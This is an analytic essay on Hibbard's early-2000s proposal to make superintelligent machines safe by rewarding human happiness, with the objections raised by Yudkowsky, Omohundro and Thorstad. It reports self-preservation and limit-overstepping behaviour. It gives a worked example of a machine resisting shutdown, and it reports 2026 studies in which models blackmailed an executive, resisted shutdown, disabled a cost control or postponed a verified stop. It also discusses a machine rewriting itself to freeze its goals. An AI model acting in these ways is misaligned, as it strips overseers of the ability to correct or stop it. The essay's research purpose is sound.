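According to Picard, the methods she described recognized only expressions, not emotions. They would classify a forced smile as a smile and miss the joy of someone keeping a straight face. She used "recognizing emotions" as shorthand for inferring them from expressions and behavior, together with reasoning about the person's situation. She thought the goal should be a computer that does this about as well as another person could, which is far from perfectly.

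Even a perfect observer might have trouble choosing a label for someone's feelings. Picard mentioned the runner Uta Pippig, who said that after winning the 100th Boston Marathon she was very happy to have won, surprised because she had not expected to, a little sad that the race was over, and somewhat fearful because of stomach pain during the race. A classifier trained to choose between "happy" and "unhappy" would presumably choose "happy", which leaves out her surprise, sadness and fear.

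Psychologists still disagree about how closely faces track feelings. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, published in 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on the six basic emotions. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not consistently enough for an observer to infer the feeling from the face. Adults scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke. The links also varied between cultures and situations.

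*Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, a 2021 paper in *Nature*, supports a more universal view of facial expressions. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyze about six million online videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to appear in particular contexts, such as weddings or fireworks, and 70% of this pattern was common to 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence about feelings, because the networks detected what was happening around people and not what they felt, and people can smile at a wedding they dread.

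The two findings are compatible, because an expression can be a useful clue on average and still be a poor guide to one person at one moment. This could distort Hibbard's reward. In an invented example, people smile during 60% of their happy moments and 20% of their other moments. Someone who is happy 80% of the time would then smile 52% of the time, and someone who is happy 20% of the time would smile 28% of the time. A machine that counted smiles would measure a gap of 24 percentage points between two people whose real gap is 60. It would overestimate the happiness of the unhappier person, who on Hibbard's account needs its help most.

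A machine could correct for some of this by getting to know people. Picard cited studies in which inhibited children had less expressive faces and voices, and she recommended that programs first learn each person's range of expression. Hibbard's superintelligence should be able to do this, since he expected it to know everybody intimately. But because the 2001 design fixes the classifier, the superintelligence might know that a cheerful-looking man was miserable and still receive positive reward for his smile.

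Differences between countries cause similar errors. In *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, published in 2022, researchers trained image-recognition networks on face collections from different countries and found that they did poorly when the collections were swapped. For happiness, both sets of networks responded to raised lip corners, and more strongly the higher the corners went. Both therefore linked smiles to the label "happy", but they had no information about whether the people pictured were happy. A separate dispute began in 2006 over how such a classifier responds to things quite unlike its training examples.

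Machines can sometimes detect differences that people miss. People often smile when frustrated, and those smiles tend to appear faster than smiles of delight. By 2012 a program at MIT could identify frustrated smiles more than 90% of the time, while human judges did worse than chance. But to train and check such a program, researchers have to know when people really are frustrated, and they cannot learn that from posed photographs.

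### General-purpose models and the law

By 2025, recognizing emotions in posed faces no longer required a specialized program. In *Evaluating the Performance of General Purpose Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions*, Benjamin Nelson and colleagues tested three commercial AI models on photographs of actors making emotional faces. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Experimental, matched or exceeded human performance overall, although all three often mislabelled fear. Hibbard (2006) had predicted in an email to Yudkowsky that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions more accurately than people do.

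Models have also become good at the other part of Picard's definition, reasoning about situations. In *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models written tests about what people feel in various situations and how best to handle those feelings. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. This makes Hibbard's assumption seem more plausible in one respect, since a machine that knows what has happened to someone does not have to rely on the person's face.

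But neither result measures happiness. The right answer for a photograph was the emotion the actor had tried to show, and the test designers supplied the right answers for the written tests. A model can score perfectly on both without anyone checking its answers against a real person's feelings.

European lawmakers made almost the same distinction. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one individual. It also cites the imbalance of power in workplaces and schools. Under the Act, detecting a smile or a frown counts as emotion recognition only if someone uses it to infer a feeling. Hibbard's classifier makes that inference,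 so an employer in the EU could not normally use it on staff.

### How well a life is going

Researchers who want to know whether people are satisfied with their lives usually ask them. A face shows at most how someone feels now, and a good life includes many bad moments. A doctoral student may look tired and worried for most of four years and still be glad to have done the degree. A student who drops out may look more relaxed but regret leaving decades later.

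Hibbard's plan to reward machines for predicted future happiness would help with cases like the dentist's chair. But the machines would still be adding up predicted expressions over a lifetime, and the student who dropped out might have the higher total. Hibbard also wanted machines to predict health and wealth, which are easier to measure than contentment, but plenty of healthy and wealthy people are dissatisfied.

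The technology Hibbard pointed to in 2002 and 2003 could support reading expressions, the first part of what he wanted, and it improved much as he expected. He assumed that a happy expression meant a happy person. To judge whether people's lives were going well, a classifier would have needed examples labelled by those people, preferably over many years. The face and voice collections of 2001 had no such labels, and Hibbard did not propose collecting them.

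## The 2002 papers and book: reinforcement learning with a simulation of the world

A machine that can recognize happiness has a reward, but it still has to learn which actions produce that reward. Hibbard's second technical assumption was that intelligence is fundamentally reinforcement learning, and that a learner in a complicated world needs a simulation model, an internal model of the world that predicts the results of its actions. He developed this idea in the two conference pieces and the book in 2002.

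### Which action earned the reward?

If a woman looks happier in June than in May, the cause may be advice the machine gave her in March, something it told her a week earlier, or the weather. Working out which earlier behavior led to a reward is the temporal credit assignment problem. In his poster, Hibbard called it the central problem for any organism or robot that has to learn. Rewards arrive late, each follows several actions, and their causes are hard to separate.

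The best-known solution is temporal-difference learning. For each situation, the learner keeps a prediction V of the total reward still to come. It doesn't wait for the final result to correct V, but uses its own prediction for the next situation, V′:

new V = V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here r is the reward in the current situation. The learning rate α determines how far the learner moves its prediction with each update, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later rewards get. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect.

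In the earlier example of the man with the decaying tooth, the machine advises him to see a dentist (reward 0), he looks miserable in the chair (−2), and he then has a month without pain (+10). In this example, all predictions start at 0, α is one half and γ is 1. The table shows the machine's predictions after each patient.

| Patients so far | Giving the advice | In the chair | Month without pain |
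|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 5 | 9.38 |
| Very many | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The credit for the painless month moves back one step with each patient. After the second patient, the machine's prediction for giving the advice is negative, because it has learned that the advice leads to the dentist's chair but not yet that relief follows. If saying nothing is worth 0, a machine that acted on its predictions then would stop recommending dentists. The prediction becomes positive only after a third patient and gets close to 8 only after many more, and each patient takes over a month.

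### Learning from events that have not happened

Hibbard was interested in this method partly because neuroscientists had found something like it in animals. When a monkey regularly gets juice shortly after a light comes on, the neurons that release dopamine at first fire when the juice arrives. After training, they fire when the light comes on, and the light also triggers a delayed signal that cancels their response to the juice. Dopamine strengthens connections between neurons, so its release when the light comes on strengthens the link between seeing the light and doing whatever brings juice.

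The delayed signal has to arrive at the right moment, and Hibbard noted that researchers had observed this mechanism only where delays were short and predictable. Such delays are enough for learning to reach for food but not for learning whom to marry. This limit applies more to the brain circuit than to the formula, which works over any delay if the learner can recognize the situations in between and has enough repetitions.

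His solution was to let the brain practice on imagined events. Years may pass between a real decision and its result, but a brain can simulate both in seconds, at a steady pace, so the known mechanism can learn from the simulation. A chess player learns this way by thinking through sequences of moves without playing them. The machine in the example could simulate a thousand patients before advising a real one.

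Others had already proposed parts of this idea. In *The Learning of World Models by Connectionist Networks*, Sutton and Pinette (1985) described how a neural network could learn a model of its world. In his poster, Hibbard also credits R. E. Suri with suggesting that an internal model represents events on a compressed time scale. Hibbard's own contributions were to identify this simulator with consciousness and to make it part of a plan for safe machines.

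Simulation makes the delays predictable, but not the events themselves. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts a person's mood from one day to the next 99% of the time, and any mistake makes all later predictions wrong. Its predictions will still be right after 30 days in 74% of cases, but after a year in less than 3%. Long-run averages can be easier to forecast than particular days, as with climate and weather, so forecasts of long-term happiness may still be possible. But a machine that practices in a simulation also learns from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that flattery keeps people happy for years, the machine may practice flattery many times before any real person tires of it.

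### Pleasure now, happiness later and other people

In the conference paper, Hibbard used the simulator for two purposes, one of which was to balance immediate gratification against long-term happiness, "in much the way that humans do for themselves". He did not describe the procedure, but it follows from the rest of the design. The machine simulates an action and its consequences, the built-in classifier estimates how happy the simulated people are, and the machine learns from those estimates as if the events had happened.

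A simulator can predict the painless month, but the discount factor γ determines whether that month outweighs the misery of the dental visit. Suppose the 10 points arrive 30 days after the 2 points of misery. If γ is 0.99 per day, the 10 points are worth 7.4 today, and the machine recommends the dentist. If γ is 0.9, they are worth only 0.4, so the machine doesn't recommend the visit and the rotting tooth goes untreated.

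People are a doubtful model for this choice. They tend to discount hyperbolically, so a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. Someone who discounts this way might book a dental appointment for next month and cancel it the evening before. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) found that a temporal-difference learner also discounts hyperbolically if it combines many different discount factors. By 2004 Hibbard had dropped the comparison with how people balance their own interests. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he asked that powerful machines weight long-term happiness heavily, which would lead them to study what causes it.

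The simulator was also meant to help with conflicts between people. Hibbard expected machines to simulate social life in detail and learn complex ways of coping with such conflicts. If two colleagues want the same promotion, a machine that simulates them both might find that one mainly wants to escape her manager and would be happier in another department, a solution that no list of rules would contain. But if both really want the job, the simulator can only forecast how each will feel under each outcome, and the machine still needs the missing rule for combining their happiness.

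He soon found a further use for the simulation model, in answering an objection about mannequins.

### Consciousness as the simulator

Hibbard defined consciousness as a simulator that lets a brain process experiences that are not occurring. While the simulator is attached to perception, it fills in details that the senses miss, which produces illusions and false memories. It detaches when people dream, remember or imagine, but pain can force it to reattach.

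He supported this with the evolutionary argument that animals with a simulator survived and reproduced better because they could assign credit over long, unpredictable delays. Hibbard also cited the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's evidence that brains constantly compare perceptions with predictions and direct conscious attention to the mismatches, where there is something to learn. For example, drivers have to think about the clutch only while they are learning to use it.

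The argument gives a good reason for brains to have simulators, but much less reason to think that the simulator is consciousness. Hibbard's Othello program searched through board positions that had not occurred, and nobody supposed it was conscious. If the word "experiences" excludes the program, the definition assumes what it was supposed to explain. Hibbard did say that consciousness was not a simple simulator like a weather model, and that it had many agile, interacting threads. That makes the simulator more complicated, but it doesn't explain why complexity should produce experience.

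Bryson also links consciousness to learning, arguing in *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection* that conscious attention exists mainly to focus learning on what the current task requires. On Bryson's account, a machine would need something similar only if it had to learn with limited resources in a changing world. By 2004, Hibbard had given consciousness a smaller role, writing that it observes while unconscious processes make the decisions and solve the puzzles.

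### What the book adds

The safety argument is in Part II of *Super-Intelligent Machines*, which opens with the chapters "Good God, Bad God" and "Brain Engineering". This account of those chapters is based on Hibbard's own summaries and related papers.

"Good God, Bad God" was already in the April 2001 draft, divided into twelve sections. The first section covers learning and emotions in place of laws, and the second covers what love means for a machine. Both match the argument of the column. Hibbard condensed this part of the book to a few lines on a slide titled *Super-intelligent Machines Must Love All Humans*, where he argued that designers should choose a machine's values because values guide learning. Later sections discuss mental illness, war, privacy, and whether there should be one machine god or many.

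Two more sections, on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and on human moral responsibility, have close counterparts in the conference paper. In that paper, Hibbard pointed out that Frankenstein created a conscious being and then took no responsibility for its happiness. He thought people would owe their machines happiness but could not safely make them desire it, since they might pursue it in ways that harm people. He hoped the problem would solve itself, because the Dalai Lama teaches that love for others leads to happiness. Hibbard's own design makes this doubtful, because if human unhappiness is a negative emotion for the machine, a machine in close contact with billions of people will have many reasons to be unhappy.

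The draft lacks "Brain Engineering", and the 2004 paper is probably the best guide to it. In that paper, Hibbard divided an artificial brain into interacting learning processes, each with its own inputs, outputs and reward. One process might take in raw images and the commands that move the body, and build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. It would be rewarded for correctly predicting what the eyes see next. Other processes would use that picture to make longer predictions or to choose actions.

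In this design, human happiness is the only reward for the machine's actions in the world. The simulation model is rewarded separately for accuracy, a feature Hibbard kept in the 2005 paper. The design also depends on built-in biases. Human brains evolved to expect certain things of the world, such as solid objects and perhaps grammar, and Hibbard wanted vision and language researchers to build equivalent expectations into machines.

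### Is intelligence reinforcement learning?

James Rogers disputed this premise on the SL4 list in October 2002. He argued that people can program intelligent behavior and that a machine must be intelligent before it can learn. Hibbard replied that he had said people learn intelligent behaviors, not intelligence itself. He conceded that "cannot" was too strong a word in his claim that such behaviors cannot be programmed, but he insisted that the claim was true in practice.

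In May 2003 Hibbard criticized the Singularity Institute for basing its plans on Bayesian reasoning, in which a reasoner revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. He considered Bayesian reasoning important but insufficient. He thought reasoning emerges from learning, because a learner has to trace causes to assign credit. Yudkowsky answered that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, "not the other way around", and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine.

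An example illustrates Yudkowsky's point. A machine wants to cheer a woman up and thinks phone calls are equally likely to work on her 80% or 20% of the time. It calls, and she cheers up. By Bayes's rule, the probability that calls work 80% of the time rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the next call will work rises from 50% to 68%. So the machine calls again. It has only updated a belief, though to an observer the reward seems to have reinforced calling.

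The machine in the example calls her because its goal is for her to be cheerful, and no amount of evidence about phone calls could have given it that goal. Yudkowsky's full claim was that reinforcement emerges in a Bayesian *decision system*, which has goals as well as beliefs. Hibbard had said only that Bayesian reasoning was not enough, and had not proposed a non-Bayesian way of reasoning. To some extent they were describing the same machine and disagreeing about which part came first.

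When Yudkowsky and Hibbard returned to the subject in June 2006, Yudkowsky said that reinforcement learning was inadequate for intelligence. Hibbard replied that it was a "formal problem statement" rather than an algorithm, and was open to any method that solves the problem. He gave evolution as an example, because survival reinforces mutations, and science as another, because successful predictions reinforce theories. He cited the computer scientist Eric Baum's book *What is Thought?* in support. Yudkowsky thought the book was really about Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and Hibbard replied with a page number.

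Yudkowsky had predicted this reply, complaining that Hibbard would count any extra ingredient he named as part of reinforcement learning. The complaint is fair, because if the term covers evolution, science and every future algorithm, calling intelligence reinforcement learning excludes hardly anything and gives an engineer little guidance. Hibbard's more specific claims are easier to test. In 2002 he had told Rogers that every known effective solution to the credit assignment problem with long, unpredictable delays "requires a simulation model of the world".

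That claim was too strong even in 2002. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes programs that evolve whole sets of rules and keep or discard each set according to its overall performance, without working out which rule deserved the credit. DeepMind's Atari-playing program later learned dozens of games without a model of what the game would do next.

Other DeepMind programs fit Hibbard's account better. *Other Minds* recounts that AlphaGo combined networks trained by reinforcement with a search through possible future moves, and that its successors AlphaZero and MuZero removed the remaining handcrafted parts. MuZero learned its own model of each game without being given the rules, and planned with that model, which is close to what Hibbard described in 2002. But its engineers built in the search, whereas Hibbard's account of reasoning would suggest that planning emerges from the reward.

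His premise has also gained prominent supporters. In "Reward is enough", DeepMind's David Silver and colleagues conjectured that good enough reinforcement learners are a path to general intelligence. Alexander (2021) replied in "Can reinforcement learning learn itself?" that designing such learners also takes intelligence, and asked what environment would reward a machine for designing them.

Language models are evidence that each man was partly right. Engineers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. This resembles Hibbard's 2004 design, in which a brain learns a model of the world by prediction and other processes use that model to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has also taught models to reason at length and correct their own mistakes, much as Hibbard would have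 expected.

Hibbard also counted prediction as reinforcement learning, which blurs an important difference. A reward measures only how well a learner did, whereas a language model is trained on exactly which word came next in the text. Most of what these models learn comes from that more detailed signal. They also learned a great deal from text alone, without the sights and sounds that Hibbard thought a machine needed first.

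Yudkowsky's position holds up better as mathematics than as engineering. Training a model to predict the next word does push it toward the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign, but nobody designed these models around Bayes's rule, and they do not follow it exactly. He had allowed for this in 2003, when he warned that people who did not understand intelligence might still build it with "truly insane amounts of computing power".

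The order of training matters more to Hibbard's proposal than who won the argument. He wanted human happiness to be the only thing that reinforces a machine's behavior in the world, so that the choice of reward would determine the machine's motive. But a language model picks up ways of behaving, including how people flatter, bargain and lie, from billions of pages of human writing before it receives its first reward.

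## Why Hibbard thought the right reward would make superintelligence safe

If reward determines what a machine wants, then whoever chooses the reward can build a machine that wants people to be happy. Hibbard built his case for safety on this idea. He never set it out step by step, but his column, the 2002 conference paper and his mailing-list posts of 2002 and 2003 contain six premises:

1. Laws cannot make a superintelligent machine safe, because they are ambiguous and nobody could judge reliably how they apply.
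2. Machines learn their behavior from reward, so the way to make them safe is to choose the right reward.
3. People are the best judges of their own interests, and their happiness expresses that judgment.
4. Engineers can define happiness by what sensors detect, whereas a goal in words means nothing to a machine until it has learned a great deal.
5. A machine with no interests of its own has no motive to harm people.
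6. People can trust safe machines to design and check more intelligent ones.

Hibbard thought the political problem was harder than this technical one, and he recalled in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that the column was mainly about politics.

### Who would judge the machine?

Suppose a machine runs a country's hospitals under Asimov's first law, which forbids it to harm anyone or let anyone come to harm. It moves the only surgeon out of a small town because it predicts that this will save lives elsewhere over the next ten years. Somebody has to decide whether the machine has broken the law. Hibbard argued that the law gives no protection if machines judge their own cases, and that the cases will be too complex for people to judge. In this example, people would have to check a forecast about millions of patients. In the column, Hibbard worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer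 looking for loopholes", and he compared laws for machines to expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which had failed to produce intelligence.

This is a good argument against laws, but much of it also applies to rewards. The classifier in the 2001 design is a fixed rule too, although a machine learned it. Hibbard could reply that a lawyer looks for loopholes because the client wants something the law forbids, while a machine that wants people to be happy has nothing to get around. That is an advantage of rewards over laws, but only where the classifier identifies happiness correctly, because the machine wants whatever the classifier detects.

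Hibbard's proposal also came to rely on human judges. In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule a government could enforce. Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain computing speed must have human happiness as its only initial reward. He guessed at a limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. Experts in human behavior would train the classifier, inspectors would check designs, and disputes would go to court, with judges, lawyers and expert witnesses.

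These judges would have an easier job than Asimov's, since they would rule on a design rather than on every decision a superintelligence made. But they would still have to decide whether a particular classifier detects "human happiness", a phrase at least as ambiguous as "harm".

### Values instead of thoughts

Hibbard argued that once people give a machine an intellect, they can control only its reward and the accuracy of its model of the world, not its thoughts. He therefore disagreed with the Singularity Institute, which wanted to make machines safe partly by shaping how they reflect on their own goals. He also wanted young machines to have well-adjusted teachers, screened as strictly as people who control major weapons.

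A list member named Durant preferred a machine that could work out for itself why its values were good. Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. A machine might predict exactly what would happen if it valued honesty above kindness, or the reverse, but it could not judge either result better without already valuing something. Hibbard was right, which supports his view that designers cannot leave the basic values for the machine to discover.

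A good reward does not necessarily produce good values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program that other researchers had trained to open chests with keys. In surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had also learned to pursue collecting keys, which usually went along with opening chests. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts many arguments for catastrophic AI risk, expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

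Hibbard's machine would also keep receiving reward throughout its life, so a habit that stopped making people happy would bring less reward and should eventually fade. This protects against mistakes that leave people able to react.

### Votes and smiles

Hibbard compared his machines to a democracy but did not address the fact that a democracy counts votes, and a voter can choose something that will make her less happy. Suppose a woman gives up a job she enjoys to look after her dying father. She expects two miserable years and wants to do it anyway. A machine that makes the same prediction would gain reward by talking her out of it, unless it also predicts that regret over staying at work would make her even unhappier.

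In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave people pairs of imaginary situations, such as one with more pay and one with more sleep, and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. The answers usually matched, so happiness is a reasonable guide to what people want. But the answers also differed systematically, which the researchers could partly explain by people's concern for a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, even very well-informed people do not always put happiness first.

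Hibbard's premise therefore combines two different instructions. A machine should respect the woman's decision if people are the best judges of their own interests, but it should try to change her mind if happiness is the measure of her interests.

Durant made the related point that happiness is a signal that a person has achieved a goal, not the goal itself. Hibbard agreed, but said that happiness plays different roles in the person's brain and the machine's. In the person, it signals that something good has happened, while the machine values seeing that signal. This describes the design accurately but doesn't answer Durant, because a machine that values the signal has no separate reason to care whether the person achieved anything.

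Hibbard did not expect machines simply to accept people's values. He hoped they would discover that tolerant people are happier than intolerant ones, and would promote tolerance. Intolerant people have not asked for this change, though most readers will like the example. If machines discovered that incurious people were happier, they would have the same reason to discourage curiosity.

### The grounding argument

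Hibbard's most original argument concerns the order in which a machine learns. The Singularity Institute had proposed "friendliness" as a machine's highest goal. The machine would work out what that meant by studying most human minds, separating what all people share from what is personal, and deriving a form of altruism from the result. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that only a superintelligence could do this. Until it became one, the machine would be learning from rewards that the institute had not defined and had left to "programmers".

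Later that month, Hibbard extended the objection to every goal stated in words, including "universal altruism". He argued that a machine can't reason even about horses until it has connected the word "horse" to how horses look, sound, smell and feel. Learning those connections already requires a reward, and a happiness classifier can supply one without using any words.

Hibbard had other reasons to distrust goals stated in words. Corporations and governments could interpret a vague goal to suit themselves. He also suspected that universal altruism was impossible, because no behavior gives everyone what they want. Even if it were possible, he feared, a machine with concerns wider than human welfare might destroy humanity for being xenophobic and violent. He knew some people would think this right, but he could not support a machine that might do it.

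Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should not act in the world at all. If it had to, he said, it could follow its programmer's instructions, perhaps with the power to veto them, because he trusted a programmer more than an infant AI. Hibbard agreed that young machines should have limited senses and limited ways of acting, but he pointed out that a machine could not learn what people have in common without access to a great many of them.

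The grounding argument shows that some reward has to come before a goal in words, at least for a machine that learns by reinforcement, but not that this first reward must be human happiness or must remain the machine's motive. In Hibbard's own 2004 design, part of the machine learns about the world by being rewarded for accurate predictions. A machine could learn what people mean by altruism in that way, before it had any power to act. Engineers could then make altruism its goal, following roughly the order in which language models already learn.

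Sensors also give only a definite answer to the question of what the machine will count. Engineers can define the wrong thing very precisely.

### A machine without an ego

Evolution made people selfish, but Hibbard (2002) argued in *FAI and SSSM* that social pressure keeps much of this selfishness in check. Very powerful people can ignore the pressure, which is why power corrupts. A machine need not start out selfish, so Hibbard thought designers should give it no interests of its own. His example of what to avoid was HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which values its own life more than the lives of the crew. He allowed no exceptions, because people could not predict where a conflict of interest with a superintelligence would lead.

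Hibbard recognized that a machine rewarded for human happiness would still develop some self-interest. To make people happy, it would try to predict their happiness more accurately, and so would try to improve itself. He thought such interests were safe because the machine would derive them from human interests, which would therefore always come first.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against this kind of reasoning a few years later. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm. In March 2008 he illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. As he explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot would resist being turned off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

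Hibbard's machine could reason in the same way, because it cannot make anyone happy while it is off. Suppose it predicts that people's average happiness will be 7 if it keeps running and 6 if it doesn't. People no longer trust it and vote to switch it off. If resisting would upset them enough to lower the average by 0.3, the machine expects 6.7 by resisting and 6 by complying, so it resists. Its wish to survive is subordinate to people's happiness, as Hibbard wanted, but the machine can still override their decision and prevent them from correcting it if its prediction is wrong.

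Another problem arises if the machine counts only the reward it will receive itself. Suppose people's happiness would be 6.5 with the machine and 7 without it. Switching it off would be better for them, but the machine would receive 6.5 a day if it stayed on and nothing if it were switched off. Hibbard's plan to use predicted happiness as reward could fix this if the predictions covered the time after the machine was gone, but he did not say whether they would.

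Omohundro's robot is more dangerous than Hibbard's machine in one important way, because it doesn't care whom it hurts. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent that also values human well-being may accept shutdown, even if staying on would help it achieve some of its goals. In his paper on power-seeking, he notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

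This defense of Hibbard is partly fair, since his machine would lose reward by making people miserable. But Thorstad has several reasons not to rob the bank, including fairness and respect for the law, while Hibbard's machine values only human happiness and considers fairness and freedom only as far as they affect it. In 2005, Hibbard added a safeguard that lets a machine expand its computing resources only if it predicts a net gain in human happiness, but this still relies on the machine's own prediction.

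### What current AI systems do when told to stop

Researchers can now test whether systems built for other purposes protect themselves. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces such behavior to the goals people assign. In one experiment it describes, several models read fictional company emails about their coming shutdown and an executive's affair. When they had no other way to achieve their goal, they tried to blackmail the executive.

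Thorstad examines another well-known test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When other researchers explained exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. So a good part of the original result came from unclear instructions.

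Two later studies tried to avoid that problem. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models routine computer work with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to keep a cost control from ending a training run, and could either ask for an extension or disable the control. Models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing the importance of the task had no comparable effect.

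In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work, and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% and 3.6% of the time on two sets of benchmark tasks, and 1.4% of the time in sessions recorded from real software developers. About 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In a benchmark task, one model, Kimi K3, confirmed a request but postponed stopping because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it.

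Models said they had put the task first in 12% to 26% of the failures to stop, depending on the setting, while many other responses expressed suspicion of the request or gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be the real cause. None of these models was working for human happiness, and nearly all stopped nearly every time if they could check the request. The results are still evidence against Hibbard's confidence that subordinate interests are safe, because an ordinary task was sometimes enough to make a model ignore a legitimate order.

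### Machines that design their successors

Hibbard expected machines to design better machines until no human inspector could understand the designs. His answer resembled a mathematical proof by induction, in which people would make sure the first machine was safe, each safe machine would build another safe one, and so every later machine would be safe too. Hibbard suggested that a machine might also ask an independently designed safe AI to check its work, if it decided this would make people happier.

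Omohundro's theory supports the second step. A machine that judges a new design by its present goals has a strong reason to pass those goals on, since a successor with different goals would work against them. But it would pass on a faulty goal just as carefully. An independent checker might not notice the fault, because Hibbard's draft regulation gives every powerful learning machine the same initial reward.

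Hibbard admitted that values might drift from one generation to the next and that nobody could guarantee the result. His best hope was to keep people "in the loop". As long as machines valued human happiness, people could correct them by being unhappy with what they did. This would catch obvious failures, but Hibbard himself warned that a superintelligence could manipulate society in ways nobody would understand. If it managed people's moods, their reactions would not be an independent check on it.

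### From smiles to a good life

Even if all six premises were true, they would show only that machines will pursue recognized happiness and pass that goal on. To solve the goal problem, Hibbard also needed recognized happiness to be the right goal and machines to understand it as their designers did. Training a classifier on faces and voices does not teach it what makes a life good, so the argument also has to connect the happiness the classifier recognizes to a good life.

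Hibbard thought a superintelligent machine rewarded for human happiness would be safe because it would learn what happiness involves. A baby first loves its mother because of warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and as its mind develops, it connects these simple values to a rich understanding of her as a person. Hibbard expected any truly intelligent machine to develop in the same way. By the end of May 2003, he was describing a machine whose model of the world "equates" happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work.

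But from a model of the world, the machine can learn only that these things cause happy faces and voices. It would promote them for that reason, and would drop them if it found an easier way to get the same result. Hibbard's own principle that values come only from other values implies that greater intelligence cannot by itself turn a cause of reward into something the machine values for its own sake. The comparison with babies gives him little support, because children inherit social emotions from evolution as well as a liking for milk, while Hibbard's machine would start with only its classifier.

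Hibbard gave another argument in June 2006, during the dispute over smiley faces. Yudkowsky had told him that examples alone do not determine which classification people want. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that people understand each other because they largely agree about how to classify things. He concluded that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn to classify things as people do and "know what we mean", if it was rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications.

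Language models have made Hibbard's prediction about understanding look fairly accurate. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused, explaining that a cure was meant to save lives and reduce suffering. It understood limits that the stated goal left out, although it only had to describe a plan, not carry one out.

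In the 2001 design, however, the reward comes from the fixed classifier, so the machine's understanding of what the designers meant would not change it. The designers could instead reward the machine for doing what they meant, but that goal is stated in words, and Hibbard had argued that a machine cannot start with such a goal.

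## First objections, 2002 to 2003: self-modification, drugs and mannequins

In December 2002, two months after his book came out, Hibbard summarized its safety argument on the SL4 mailing list. Yudkowsky answered that a machine rewarded for human happiness would cripple its own motives as soon as it could rewrite its program. In May 2003 he added that it could earn its reward by drugging people or replacing them with mannequins. Hibbard replied to each objection within a day, but two of his replies require opposite kinds of machines.

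### A machine that edits its own motives

Yudkowsky's first argument concerns a machine that has learned its goals from past rewards and has a mechanism that changes those goals when new rewards arrive. Once the machine can edit its own program, it can check whether each part helps it achieve its current goals. The mechanism that changes goals doesn't help, because a later version of the machine with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. So the machine deletes the mechanism and keeps its current goals permanently.

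Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky must have in mind a crude learner without a simulation model, and suspected him of mistaking the proposal for B. F. Skinner's behaviorism. Yudkowsky answered later the same day that he had assumed a simulation model all along, because a machine that can program must be able to imagine results. A programmer writing new code works from an idea of what the program should do, rather than only repeating lines that earned praise before. He wrote that a simple reinforcement learner "flash-freezes itself" the moment it becomes able to modify itself.

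Hibbard's first answer fails because having a simulation model makes the problem worse. A learner without one could not foresee what deleting part of itself would do, so it would have no reason to try.

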